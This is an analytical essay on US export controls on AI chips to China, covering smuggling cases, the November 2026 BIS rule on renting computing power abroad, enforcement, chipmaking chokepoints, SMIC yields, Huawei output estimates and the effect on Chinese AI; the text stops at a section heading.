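On 8 December 2025, the day President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a smuggling case. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the American server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, but not the company itself. The prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and that at least $510 million worth went to China in a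 few weeks of 2025.

Singapore charged three men in February 2025 with deceiving suppliers about who would end up with servers, in transactions worth $390 million. The charge was fraud, since Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. That charge depends on the alleged deception, so prosecutors would have had a much weaker case if the suppliers had known the truth and sold the servers anyway.

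The two American cases together involve about $670 million of chips, a small fraction of the trade that SemiAnalysis describes for 2026 alone. Prosecutors take years to build a case, so these cases concern earlier shipments and are weak evidence of how much of the 2026 trade prosecutors will eventually catch.

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, is the most important unresolved case. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole*, it used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the computing power to large Chinese technology companies. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Alice Huang, then a Megaspeed executive, helped broker $12 billion of deals with Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. US policymakers are also looking into whether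 she acted for the Chinese government.

The $12 billion is not an estimate of smuggling. Any chips that Megaspeed or its customers moved to China without a licence were smuggled. If the chips stayed in Malaysia and Chinese customers used them over the internet, that was probably legal at the time, unless Megaspeed's ultimate parent was in China. In that case, the company needed a licence to buy the chips at all. American and Singaporean authorities have been investigating Megaspeed since at least 2025. Nvidia said that year that its own visits had found no sign of diversion.

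### Chinese-owned companies abroad

In October 2023 BIS extended its licence requirement for AI chips to buyers anywhere in the world whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, were in China or another country under an American arms embargo. ByteDance's Singapore office, for example, needed a licence as its Beijing office did.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 then rewrote the same paragraph of the regulations to require licences for almost every country. That May, BIS said it wouldn't enforce the rule, but it didn't say whether the older licence requirement for Chinese-owned buyers was also suspended. Meanwhile, Chinese companies were turning to data centres in Southeast Asia for the computing power they couldn't buy at home.

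On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that the licence requirement for Chinese-owned buyers still applied. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026), the requirement came before the Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce that rule had never suspended it.

China's commerce ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls and disrupting the chip supply chain. Lawyers interviewed in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) thought the guidance clarified existing law and would have less practical effect than the diplomatic reaction suggested.

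The lawyers' reading is better because the requirement was in the 2023 rule. In January 2026 BIS also kept its presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies located outside China, which would have made no sense if they could buy chips freely. But the guidance still mattered, because exporters had been able to argue for a year that BIS had told companies to ignore the relevant paragraph, and after 31 May they no longer could.

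In the guidance, BIS said that bona fide data centre operators who otherwise followed the regulations could keep using chips they already had. It also did not require a licence when a Chinese company's subsidiary rented chips owned by someone else.

### Why renting a chip was not an export

A customer who rents a chip sends data and a program to the data centre and gets results back, but never receives the chip. The BIS opinions of 2009 and 2014 that exempt remote use of software also exempt rented computing capacity, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

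Chinese companies began renting computing power early on to get around the controls. iFlyTek, a speech recognition company on the Entity List, rented access to A100s through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. The listing stopped American companies from sending iFlyTek chips without a licence, but it didn't stop cloud companies from running iFlyTek's programs on them.

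BIS had partial remedies. In May 2025 it warned that selling chips to a cloud company could require a licence if the seller knew that Chinese customers would use them to train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning did not cover training ordinary commercial chatbots. According to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), BIS was mapping in August 2026 how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad. The release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had drawn attention to the practice.

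The House's January 2026 bill on remote use, the Remote Access Security Act, had not become law when BIS issued its own rule in November.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The rule avoids this problem by controlling the chip instead of the rental. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced AI chip abroad needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use it to provide "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster explains that "significant" means the chips involved have a combined total processing performance (TPP, the measure BIS uses for single chips) of more than 12,000,000.

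| Chip | TPP of one chip | Most chips within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | 333 |
| GB200 (Blackwell, in 72-chip racks) | about 40,000 | 300 |
| B300 (later Blackwell) | about 56,000 | 214 |

An operator could therefore rent Chinese customers at most four full racks of GB200s. The B300 scores higher than the B200 mainly because it is faster at 4-bit arithmetic. The two are about equally fast for 16-bit training, so a customer training a model could get more computing power within the limit by renting B200s.

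The limit is far too low for training a frontier model. At 40% efficiency, 757 H100s would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 operations. But the limit still allows the training of smaller, useful models. The H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3 had 2.7 times the permitted TPP in total and finished the run in about two months, and 757 of them would take about five months.

The limit's effect depends heavily on whether an operator must count its Chinese customers' use together or separately. Morrison Foerster describes the limit as applying to computing power for Chinese "companies", while the Wiley Rein alert refers to "an entity". A combined limit would let a data centre serve only a few Chinese customers, whereas a separate limit for each customer would let ten of them rent 757 H100s apiece.

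Operators also have to count "linked data centres" as one. These are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single unit. This prevents a company from splitting one large cluster among neighbouring buildings to stay below the limit. A customer could still rent less than the limit from each of several unconnected operators, although training one model across them would be slow and awkward.

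The usual knowledge standard applies, so awareness of a high probability is enough. Sellers are expected to investigate their customers' direct and indirect ownership, so an exporter can't just accept an operator's description of its business. But the exporter has to judge the data centre's plans at the time of the sale, and the operator may sign a Chinese tenant a year later. The rule treats that change of use as a new transfer, so the operator then needs a licence itself, even if it had no part in the original export.

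Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". The deadline is 17 February 2027, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If a chip has been in Malaysia since 2024 and has served the same Chinese customer throughout, nobody is exporting it or changing its use, so it is hard to say what act would need a licence. BIS can still refuse to let the operator buy more chips, as it threatens to do. That should be enough to make an operator apply for a licence unless it was planning to close anyway.

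Morrison Foerster also reports that the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal. An operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions would have a strong defence.

The rule separately requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. Johnson reports that the commerce secretary determined that these countries have a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Sales to buyers with American headquarters are exempt, but the seller must report them. A Malaysian hospital now needs a licence to buy eight H200s, while Amazon can equip a data centre in the same city without one. BIS relies on the end-use test alone in most other large data centre markets, such as Japan and India, so some of the rental business may move there.

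The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use TSMC, which had unknowingly made dies that ended up in Huawei's chips.

Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can also legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. The November rule applies only when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so it does not cover chips that stay in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act could close this gap because it would regulate remote access itself.

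### Should the United States restrict rental?

For Washington, renting computing power to Chinese developers has advantages over selling them chips. The operator knows who is paying and how many chips they use, and it can cut a customer off in minutes, whereas Washington cannot switch off an H200 that is already in Shanghai. Rental income also goes to companies outside China. If officials want Chinese developers to depend on American technology, renting gives them more leverage than selling.

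Cloud companies can help enforce the controls only if they monitor how customers use their chips and report what they find. They can tell a large training run from an ordinary website, because the run keeps thousands of chips busy and exchanging data for weeks. They normally can't see what the model is for, and a company that depends on Chinese customers has little reason to ask. Megaspeed's business shows how much computing power can be supplied this way while officials in Washington disagree about what is happening.

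A more basic limit on revoking access to rented chips is that the customer can download the model's weights when training ends, and nobody can revoke those. A developer with a large enough cluster could finish a frontier training run before an agency had decided whether to object. Cutting off access works much better against inference, because the customer needs the chips every day.

The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warns that limits on remote access to advanced chips would probably hold back AI development in the United States as well as abroad. Cloud companies would have to check customers' identity and ownership, and some of their legitimate foreign customers would go elsewhere. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* also expects such checks to be necessary, but calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that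 can't buy chips. If BIS controls the chips but leaves the rental market open, it mostly changes where Chinese companies train their models.

A more immediate problem is that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia hardware. Stan (2026), in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reports that thousands of B300s came up for sale after the rule, and that a vendor in Shenzhen said he also sold to Russians and Iranians. Some chips that were visible in a Malaysian data centre in October may therefore end up in China, where American officials can neither see them nor switch them off. Smugglers make such sales without the licence that the BIS rule requires.

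The case for restricting rental is strongest for training frontier-scale models, because the customer keeps the trained model, which the chip controls are supposed to deny. The case is weak for a few hundred chips that serve a commercial product, and a threshold is a sensible way to separate the two. It is harder to say whether 12,000,000 is the right number. A limit several times higher would still make a frontier run take years, and would leave more Chinese inference on machines that American or allied companies control.

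The policy as a whole is also hard to reconcile with the H200 sales. In the first half of 2026, BIS approved the sale of 75,000 H200s to a single Chinese buyer for installation in China. In November, it required a licence before a foreign data centre could rent 758 H200s to the same buyer. Officials who worry about what Chinese companies do with H200s should prefer that they rent the chips abroad rather than install them in China.

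### What BIS can enforce

In 2025 BIS had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, Grunewald and Fist reported. Even with several times as many officers, it could physically inspect only some of the data centres in the five countries, and inspectors can confirm that the chips are there but not who is logged in to them.

Companies at the top of the supply chain do much of the enforcing, however. Within three weeks of the rule, Nvidia had reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, Dell and Super Micro had told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders, and banks had suspended loans for related projects. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business. BIS achieved this without inspecting anything, because these companies have much to lose in the United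 States. Their caution also hurts legitimate buyers, and it has no effect on dealers who already have the hardware.

It also matters how much BIS wants to enforce the rule, because it must process the licences and investigate violations. BIS (2026) unusually announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Chris McGuire told The Wall Street Journal that this showed Commerce had "resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end", according to TechSpot. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had publicly accused Commerce of blocking action on Megaspeed for months. But The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that Commerce was completing a rule of this kind, so the quarrel may have been over its timing or terms.

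The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to build location verification into controlled chips. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a request that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip from a server in Singapore takes less than 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. A round trip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

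A slow response doesn't prove that a chip has moved, because networks are often slower than the physical limit, and a chip with no internet connection can't respond at all. But BIS could send its few officers to the sites whose chips had stopped responding, instead of choosing sites almost at random. Nvidia has already built optional software that lets data centre operators check their chips' locations, so location checks are technically plausible for new chips. They would do less about the hundreds of thousands of older chips already in circulation, and they would give Beijing another reason to distrust American hardware.

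Location checks wouldn't help with rental, since a chip in Malaysia rented by a company in Beijing would pass every time. To see who is renting the chips, BIS needs the operators' customer records, which it can demand as a condition of a licence. In the five named countries, almost every large non-American buyer now has to apply for a licence. Elsewhere, an operator that doesn't think it needs one has no reason to send BIS its records.

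## Whether equipment controls have held back Chinese chipmaking

Chinese companies would have little reason to smuggle or rent Nvidia chips if Chinese fabs could make equally good ones in large numbers. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan restrict exports of chipmaking equipment to prevent that, and so far Chinese fabs still can't. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It is harder to tell how much of that gap the controls caused, and whether they have also given Chinese suppliers the customers they need to close it.

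### Testing the chokepoints

A step in the supply chain is a chokepoint if few companies can perform it, a country cut off from those companies would need a long time to replace them, and the country couldn't get the same result another way in the meantime.

**EUV lithography** machines have one supplier, ASML, and are extremely hard to copy. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), each has over 100,000 parts and makes its light by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin a second. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had nevertheless built a prototype, partly from components of older ASML machines. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025) adds that the government wants working chips from it by 2028, though 2030 is considered more realistic. ASML delivered its first EUV research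 machines in 2006, and chipmakers didn't start mass production with EUV until about 2019. China may need less time, because its engineers know that the design works and some of them used to build it at ASML. Chipmakers can also work around the lack of EUV by using multipatterning on DUV machines.

**Immersion DUV lithography** has no such workaround for advanced chips. ASML ships 90% of these machines and Nikon of Japan makes most of the rest. SMIC has been testing a Chinese immersion machine designed for 28-nanometre chips and, according to the American Enterprise Institute, is now trying to make 7-nanometre chips with it. But China already owns several hundred DUV machines, and the institute estimates that Chinese buyers took about 90 of the 129 immersion machines ASML shipped in 2024. A ban on new sales would therefore limit growth in China's chip output much more than it would reduce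 current output.

**High-bandwidth memory** (HBM) has three main suppliers, and China made very little of it when BIS restricted sales in December 2024. But HBM consists of stacked DRAM, and China's Changxin Memory Technologies (CXMT) was only a couple of years behind the leaders in DRAM. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) counts 13 million HBM stacks that Chinese companies had stockpiled. Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month between BIS announcing the control and requiring full compliance. A Huawei Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so that month's shipments alone were enough for 875,000 chips, more than Huawei's whole output in 2025.

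Components could be the best remaining chokepoint for machines already in China. A DUV machine needs a new laser from time to time, and ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* names two main suppliers, ASML's subsidiary Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton. But Beijing RSLaser might be able to replace them, and companies that make unauthorised copies of parts are common in the industry. A laser is also easier to smuggle than a whole lithography machine. ChinaTalk concludes that nobody knows how well Chinese fabs would cope without foreign parts.

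### How older machines print 7-nanometre chips

A standard formula gives the narrowest line that a lithography machine can print in a dense repeating pattern:

line width = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and k depends on the chemistry and the pattern. In a single exposure, k can't fall below 0.25. An immersion machine uses 193-nanometre light with an aperture of 1.35, so its limit is about 36 nanometres, or lines that repeat every 72 nanometres. The finest wiring on a 7-nanometre chip repeats about every 40 nanometres. An EUV machine, with 13.5-nanometre light and an aperture of 0.33, could in theory print lines that repeat every 20 nanometres, so it can make this wiring in one exposure.

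With an immersion machine, a fab can print every second line, then shift the pattern slightly and print the others in the gaps. Any error in the shift puts lines too close together, so each extra exposure adds a chance of failure. The fab can also print widely spaced lines, deposit a thin film on both sides of each one and etch away the original, which leaves two thin lines for every printed one, or four if the process is repeated. This method needs less precise alignment but more deposition and etching. BIS therefore added many deposition and etching tools to its controls in December 2024 and said it wanted to make such multipatterning harder, according to CSIS.

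A 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and the dozen or so most critical layers need two to four exposures each. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese fabs use one and a half to two times as much machine time per wafer as TSMC. It also cites estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50% more than TSMC's and that as few as 20% of the dies on a wafer work.

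The extra steps also take time. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into finished Ascend processors, while TSMC needs about three for similar chips. The delay slows learning as well as delivery, because engineers may wait most of a year to see the full effect of a process change on finished chips.

### What a low yield costs

Each Ascend 910C contains two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and about 80 such dies fit on a 300-millimetre wafer. At a 20% yield, 16 dies work, which is enough for eight chips. At a 60% yield, 48 work, which is enough for 24. The fab spends the same on the wafer either way, so the wafer cost per chip is three times as high at the lower yield.

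Defects reduce the yield of large dies most because each die covers more area where a defect might fall. If defects are scattered at random, the yield is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area. Epoch AI's example assumes a 70% yield for a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres, which implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, a die of 800 square millimetres would yield only 12%. The table applies this defect rate to Huawei's two latest AI chips.

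| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of each die | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Dies that fit on a wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Working dies | 14 | 50 |
| Chips, at two dies each | 7 | 25 |

The smaller die gives Huawei more than twice as much working silicon from each wafer. Actual yields are probably higher for both chips, because designers can switch off a faulty section and sell the rest.

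This helps to explain why the Ascend 950, Huawei's new chip for 2026, has less processing power on paper than the 910C. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, takes the drop as a possible sign that Chinese fabs are struggling. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the dies smaller to improve the yield. The two explanations are compatible, because Huawei would have had less need to shrink the dies if SMIC could make large ones reliably.

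### The dies from TSMC

Many of Huawei's earlier AI chips contained dies made in Taiwan. US rules had barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020, but in 2023 and 2024 it made nearly 3 million dies for Huawei's Ascend chips, believing they were for another customer. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million worth of wafers through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that has denied doing business with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo in 2024 after a TSMC die turned up in a Huawei chip.

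The dies were enough for about 1.4 million 910Cs. SMIC would have needed more than 200,000 wafers to make as many at the 18% yield above. The American Enterprise Institute believes that most of the Ascend chips shipped in 2025 used dies from TSMC. Huawei's rising output in 2024 and 2025 is therefore poor evidence of progress in Chinese manufacturing.

BIS responded in January 2025 with what CSIS calls the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. Foundries, which manufacture other companies' designs, could previously treat a design as harmless unless they had reason to suspect otherwise. Now they must presume that any logic chip of roughly the 16-nanometre generation or later is a restricted AI chip. A foundry can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved the designer, or if the foundry or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with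 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. The count covers the finished package because a customer could order several small dies and join them later.

The rule should make it much harder to repeat the Sophgo scheme for AI processors, since a new customer can't get a large chip made just by claiming it's something else. It does less to restrict other chips. Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that Huawei was still getting network switches and data-centre processors from TSMC through shell companies. If so, Huawei could use more of SMIC's capacity for its Ascend AI processors.

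### How much China makes

No Chinese company publishes its output of advanced chips, so outsiders have to infer it. These are the most detailed recent estimates:

| | 2025 | 2026 | Who made the estimate, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below, wafers a month at year end | 45,000 | 60,000 | Patel and colleagues, a forecast from SemiAnalysis's own data, which they call conservative |
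| Huawei Ascend chips | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Epoch AI; for 2026 it added up the chips that each source of memory could support |
| CXMT's HBM production, wafers a month at year end | 5,000 | 30,000 | SemiAnalysis, as used by Epoch AI |

Other figures for Huawei's 2025 output are far lower. McGuire, the former Biden official, lists 200,000 from the Commerce Department and 300,000 to 400,000 from people familiar with Huawei's plans. He also cites SemiAnalysis for an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000, but Patel and colleagues put 2025 output at 805,000 and expected about 300,000 for 2026 if Huawei had only Chinese memory, so he may have used the figure for the wrong year. Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 is close to theirs but doesn't independently confirm it, because Epoch AI's model uses SemiAnalysis data.

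People also confuse dies with chips. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* repeats a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, enough for only 800,000 chips with two dies each. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips implies about 3 million dies. That estimate matches a later Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's plans, so Huawei seems to have raised its target.

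Patel and colleagues predicted that China would make fewer Ascend chips in 2026 than in 2025 because its stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would run out. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output instead nearly doubled. But half of the 2026 total consists of the 950PR, which probably uses slower memory similar to that in phones and laptops. Huawei designed the 950PR for the part of inference in which the chip reads the user's prompt, where memory speed matters less. Of the other 750,000 chips, which have HBM, 430,000 use the remaining stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025, 240,000 use Chinese HBM, and 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative. On these estimates, the number of chips with HBM fell slightly, roughly as Patel and colleagues expected, but they underestimated how useful Huawei would find other memory.

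**Manufacturing capacity.** It is less clear whether SMIC's capacity is also a limit. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) calls capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design, and Tom's Hardware describes Huawei and Cambricon as rivals for the same wafers. Yet the estimates above suggest that SMIC has ample spare capacity. At 50 working dies per wafer, Epoch AI's 1.07 million Ascend 950s would need about 3,600 wafers a month, and forty million phone chips a year would need perhaps 10,000 more. Together, that is less than a third of the capacity that SemiAnalysis gives for the end of 2025.

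Either SMIC has less advanced capacity than SemiAnalysis thinks, or its yields are much worse than in Epoch AI's example, or other customers take more of the wafers. A shortage of lithography machines is a less likely explanation. If the roughly 90 machines bought in 2024 ran nonstop, they could expose about 180,000 wafers a month at 100 exposures each, though fabs use many of them for older chips and memory.

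SMIC's accounts don't settle whether equipment controls have held back Chinese chipmaking, because most of its business is in older chips, which the controls deliberately leave alone. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that the company had its first $3 billion quarter in the spring of 2026 and ran at 93.7% of capacity. Its share of foundry revenue was 5.4%, just behind Samsung's 5.9%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that when revenue reached $3.19 billion in the third quarter, SMIC's co-chief executive credited power, memory and controller chips for AI equipment, none of which is an AI processor.

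CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* puts Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market at 10 to 15% before the controls tightened, 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. In etching and thin-film deposition it was 40%. CSIS doesn't explain how these shares were calculated. It thinks the gains probably came mostly from tools for older chips.

### A gap that persists

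McGuire argues that the controls have made China fall behind in both the quality and the quantity of its AI chips. If he is right, SMIC should remain stuck near 7 nanometres, Huawei's chips should fall further behind Nvidia's, and Huawei should be unable to compensate by making more chips.

All three predictions have held so far. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. SMIC has reportedly begun pilot production at 5 nanometres, but still with DUV. In late 2025, McGuire estimated that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's and expected it to be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. Epoch AI now calculates a ratio of about seven, and also expects roughly seventeen next year. Huawei made more chips in 2026 than the one million in McGuire's middle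 forecast, but its total computing output is still below 4% of Nvidia's, the figure in his most generous scenario.

These results don't prove that the controls are the cause. SMIC was already about four years behind TSMC when it sold its first 7-nanometre chips in 2022. Samsung and Intel have had unrestricted access to EUV and still trail TSMC, so SMIC would probably trail it even with EUV. TSMC's advantage over SMIC in transistor density is staying at about two to one, so much of the widening gap between the best Chinese and foreign chips comes from Nvidia's designs and from joining more silicon in one package.

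SMIC's pace is better evidence. It went from 14 nanometres in 2019 to 7 in 2022. In 2023, after SMIC's 7-nanometre chip appeared in a Huawei phone, CSIS judged that the gap with the rest of the world had shrunk despite American efforts. Three years later SMIC still uses 5-to-7-nanometre-class processes, which is about where multipatterning becomes very expensive. The most plausible reason is the Dutch refusal to license EUV exports, which dates from 2019 and so can't be attributed to the October 2022 rules.

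The HBM control has the clearest effect on quantity. Patel and colleagues calculate that Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited HBM, compared with 300,000 using only Chinese memory. The higher number is an upper bound, since at the 18% yield above it would take about 59,000 wafers a month, almost all the advanced capacity they expected SMIC to have. But even a quarter of the difference would be more than a million chips. In the 2025 trade talks, Chinese negotiators asked Washington to relax the HBM control but didn't ask for lithography machines, which also suggests that the control hurts China.

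The effect of the 2022 controls on other tools is the hardest to judge. SMIC has kept adding advanced capacity, and AI Central reports that it planned to double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026. It could do so partly because it had bought machines from allied countries before those countries adopted similar controls. CSIS notes that China's total chip output fell by 9.8% in 2022, but the October rules covered less than three months of that year, and demand for chips was falling worldwide. *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire's (2025) testimony to Congress, describes the equipment controls as "working—but not well enough". There is more direct evidence that they fall short than that they are working.

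### A faster push for self-reliance

CSIS argues that the controls have mainly sped up China's effort to replace foreign suppliers. That effort began in 2014, before the controls, so they did not start it. China has spent an estimated $150 billion of public money on it, and in 2015 set a target of making 70% of the chips it uses by 2025.

CSIS makes a more careful version of the argument, which focuses on customers. Chinese fabs and electronics companies had preferred foreign products because they were better, despite years of official pressure. A toolmaker that can't sell to leading fabs doesn't learn what goes wrong with its machines in production, so it stays behind. Once a fab fears losing its American supplier, it has a commercial reason to accept a worse Chinese tool and help improve it.

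If this version is right, purchases of Chinese tools should have been low despite the subsidies and then risen after the controls, which is what happened. China also missed its 70% target for chips, reaching only about 30%, but beat its 30% target for tools. This supports CSIS's argument, because foreign controls threatened buyers most directly in the tool market. But Chinese toolmakers may also have done well because China was building many fabs for older chips, for which their products were already good enough, so the controls probably account for only part of the rise.

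The argument also implies that Chinese companies should reach the frontier sooner, and the evidence for that is mixed. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese etching and deposition tools are already at or near the level that advanced chips require. Chinese lithography tools are below that level. The EUV prototype is impressive, but Huawei has been recruiting ASML's engineers since at least 2020, according to Heise's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*. By then the Dutch had stopped licensing EUV machines and Washington had put Huawei on the Entity List, so those earlier restrictions may well have prompted the recruiting, but the 2022 rules did not.

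Controls can also lead engineers to try other ways of fitting more transistors on a chip. Because SMIC can't make transistors much smaller, Huawei plans to stack two layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It reports that its first partly stacked phone chip, in 2026, fits 54% more transistors into the same area. Epoch AI finds that most of the tools for bonding the layers are free of export controls. However, stacking lowers yield because both dies must work. At the defect rate above, half of all stacks of two phone chips would work, but fewer than 2% of stacks of two 800-square-millimetre dies would. Huawei doesn't plan to use the technique in an Ascend chip until 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to ship stacked logic on a much finer process.

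The controls can hold back Chinese fabs and help Chinese toolmakers at the same time, so a rising share of Chinese tools doesn't show that the controls have failed to slow chipmaking. If SMIC could buy EUV machines and the best American etchers, it would probably buy fewer Chinese tools and make better chips. The two arguments can both be right about the years since 2022, but they differ on how soon the toolmakers' gains will benefit the fabs.

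Chinese chipmakers are likely to make progress in memory first. Epoch AI considers an optimistic case in which China makes 18 times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce computing power equivalent to 12 to 18 million H100s a year, up from about 0.9 million in 2026. That would be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028, but more than half of Nvidia's estimated output for 2026.

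Faster Chinese self-reliance, which critics often cite, is a reason to relax the controls only if China would slow down in response. Ma reports that Chinese industry observers consider the shift to domestic suppliers irreversible, whether Washington tightens its controls or loosens them. Global Times has reason to encourage that belief, but if it is true, lifting the controls now would give Chinese fabs better machines without removing their reason to develop their own. Faster self-reliance is therefore a stronger argument against new controls on tools that Chinese buyers still prefer to import than for removing existing controls.

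## Whether the controls have held back Chinese AI

In 2026 the best Chinese AI models were roughly six to eight months behind the best American ones. The gap alone does not show whether the controls worked, though supporters cite it as a success and critics point to how small it is. The effect of the controls is the difference between Chinese AI today and Chinese AI as it would have been without them, which nobody can observe. If the gap is eight months, the controls set Chinese developers back five months if their models would have trailed by three months anyway, and had no effect on the gap if they would have trailed by eight.

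Comparing Chinese AI before and after the controls doesn't show much about their effect. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after BIS issued the October 2022 rule, and spending on AI then rose so fast everywhere that its effects are hard to separate from those of the controls. Other countries are poor comparisons too, because good models evidently depend on more than access to chips. European developers can buy any Nvidia chip they can afford, yet the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

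The claim that the controls have held back Chinese AI depends on whether China has had less computing power than it would have had without them, whether that shortage has made its models later or weaker, and whether the delay matters strategically.

### Does China have less computing power than it would have had?

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The estimate is based on customs and production data and includes chips that China makes itself.

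Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5% at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen over time. This count excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s through 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). Google's 5 million H100 equivalents were about a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Adding the smuggled chips would raise the Chinese share to 8 or 9%, close to the customs-based figure. Neither estimate includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

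The controls did not necessarily cause China's small share. The rest of the world got only about 18%, even though most of it could buy chips fairly freely. Chinese AI companies also have less money to spend. Epoch AI calculates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. They would probably have bought fewer chips than their American competitors even without the controls, although a chip shortage also leaves a company with less to sell.

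Unmet demand is better evidence. According to BIS records, companies applied for licences to sell China 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips were a third of China's total at the end of 2025, which would imply a total of about 2 million H100 equivalents. Approving every application could have more than doubled that. McGuire calculates that three million H200s would have given China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The applications may overstate demand, because buyers who expect officials to cut their requests have reason to ask for more than they need.

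Beijing's own limits on imports make the effect of the controls harder to estimate. If Washington had dropped its controls in January 2026, Beijing would still have kept out many of the chips they covered. But Beijing adopted these limits largely because the controls had made it unwilling to rely on American suppliers. If there had been no controls since 2022, the Chinese market would probably have been more open.

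Nvidia's earlier sales roughly indicate how large the controls' effect could be. In November 2023 the company told investors that China and a few other restricted destinations had brought in 20 to 25% of its data-centre revenue in recent quarters. If China had kept a similar share of the world's computing power, it would now have about twice what it has. That estimate is probably high, because Chinese companies were stockpiling at the time and American spending has since grown enormously. But only a very large fall in Chinese demand would remove the effect, so China almost certainly has less computing power under the controls than it would have had without them.

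### How far behind Chinese models are

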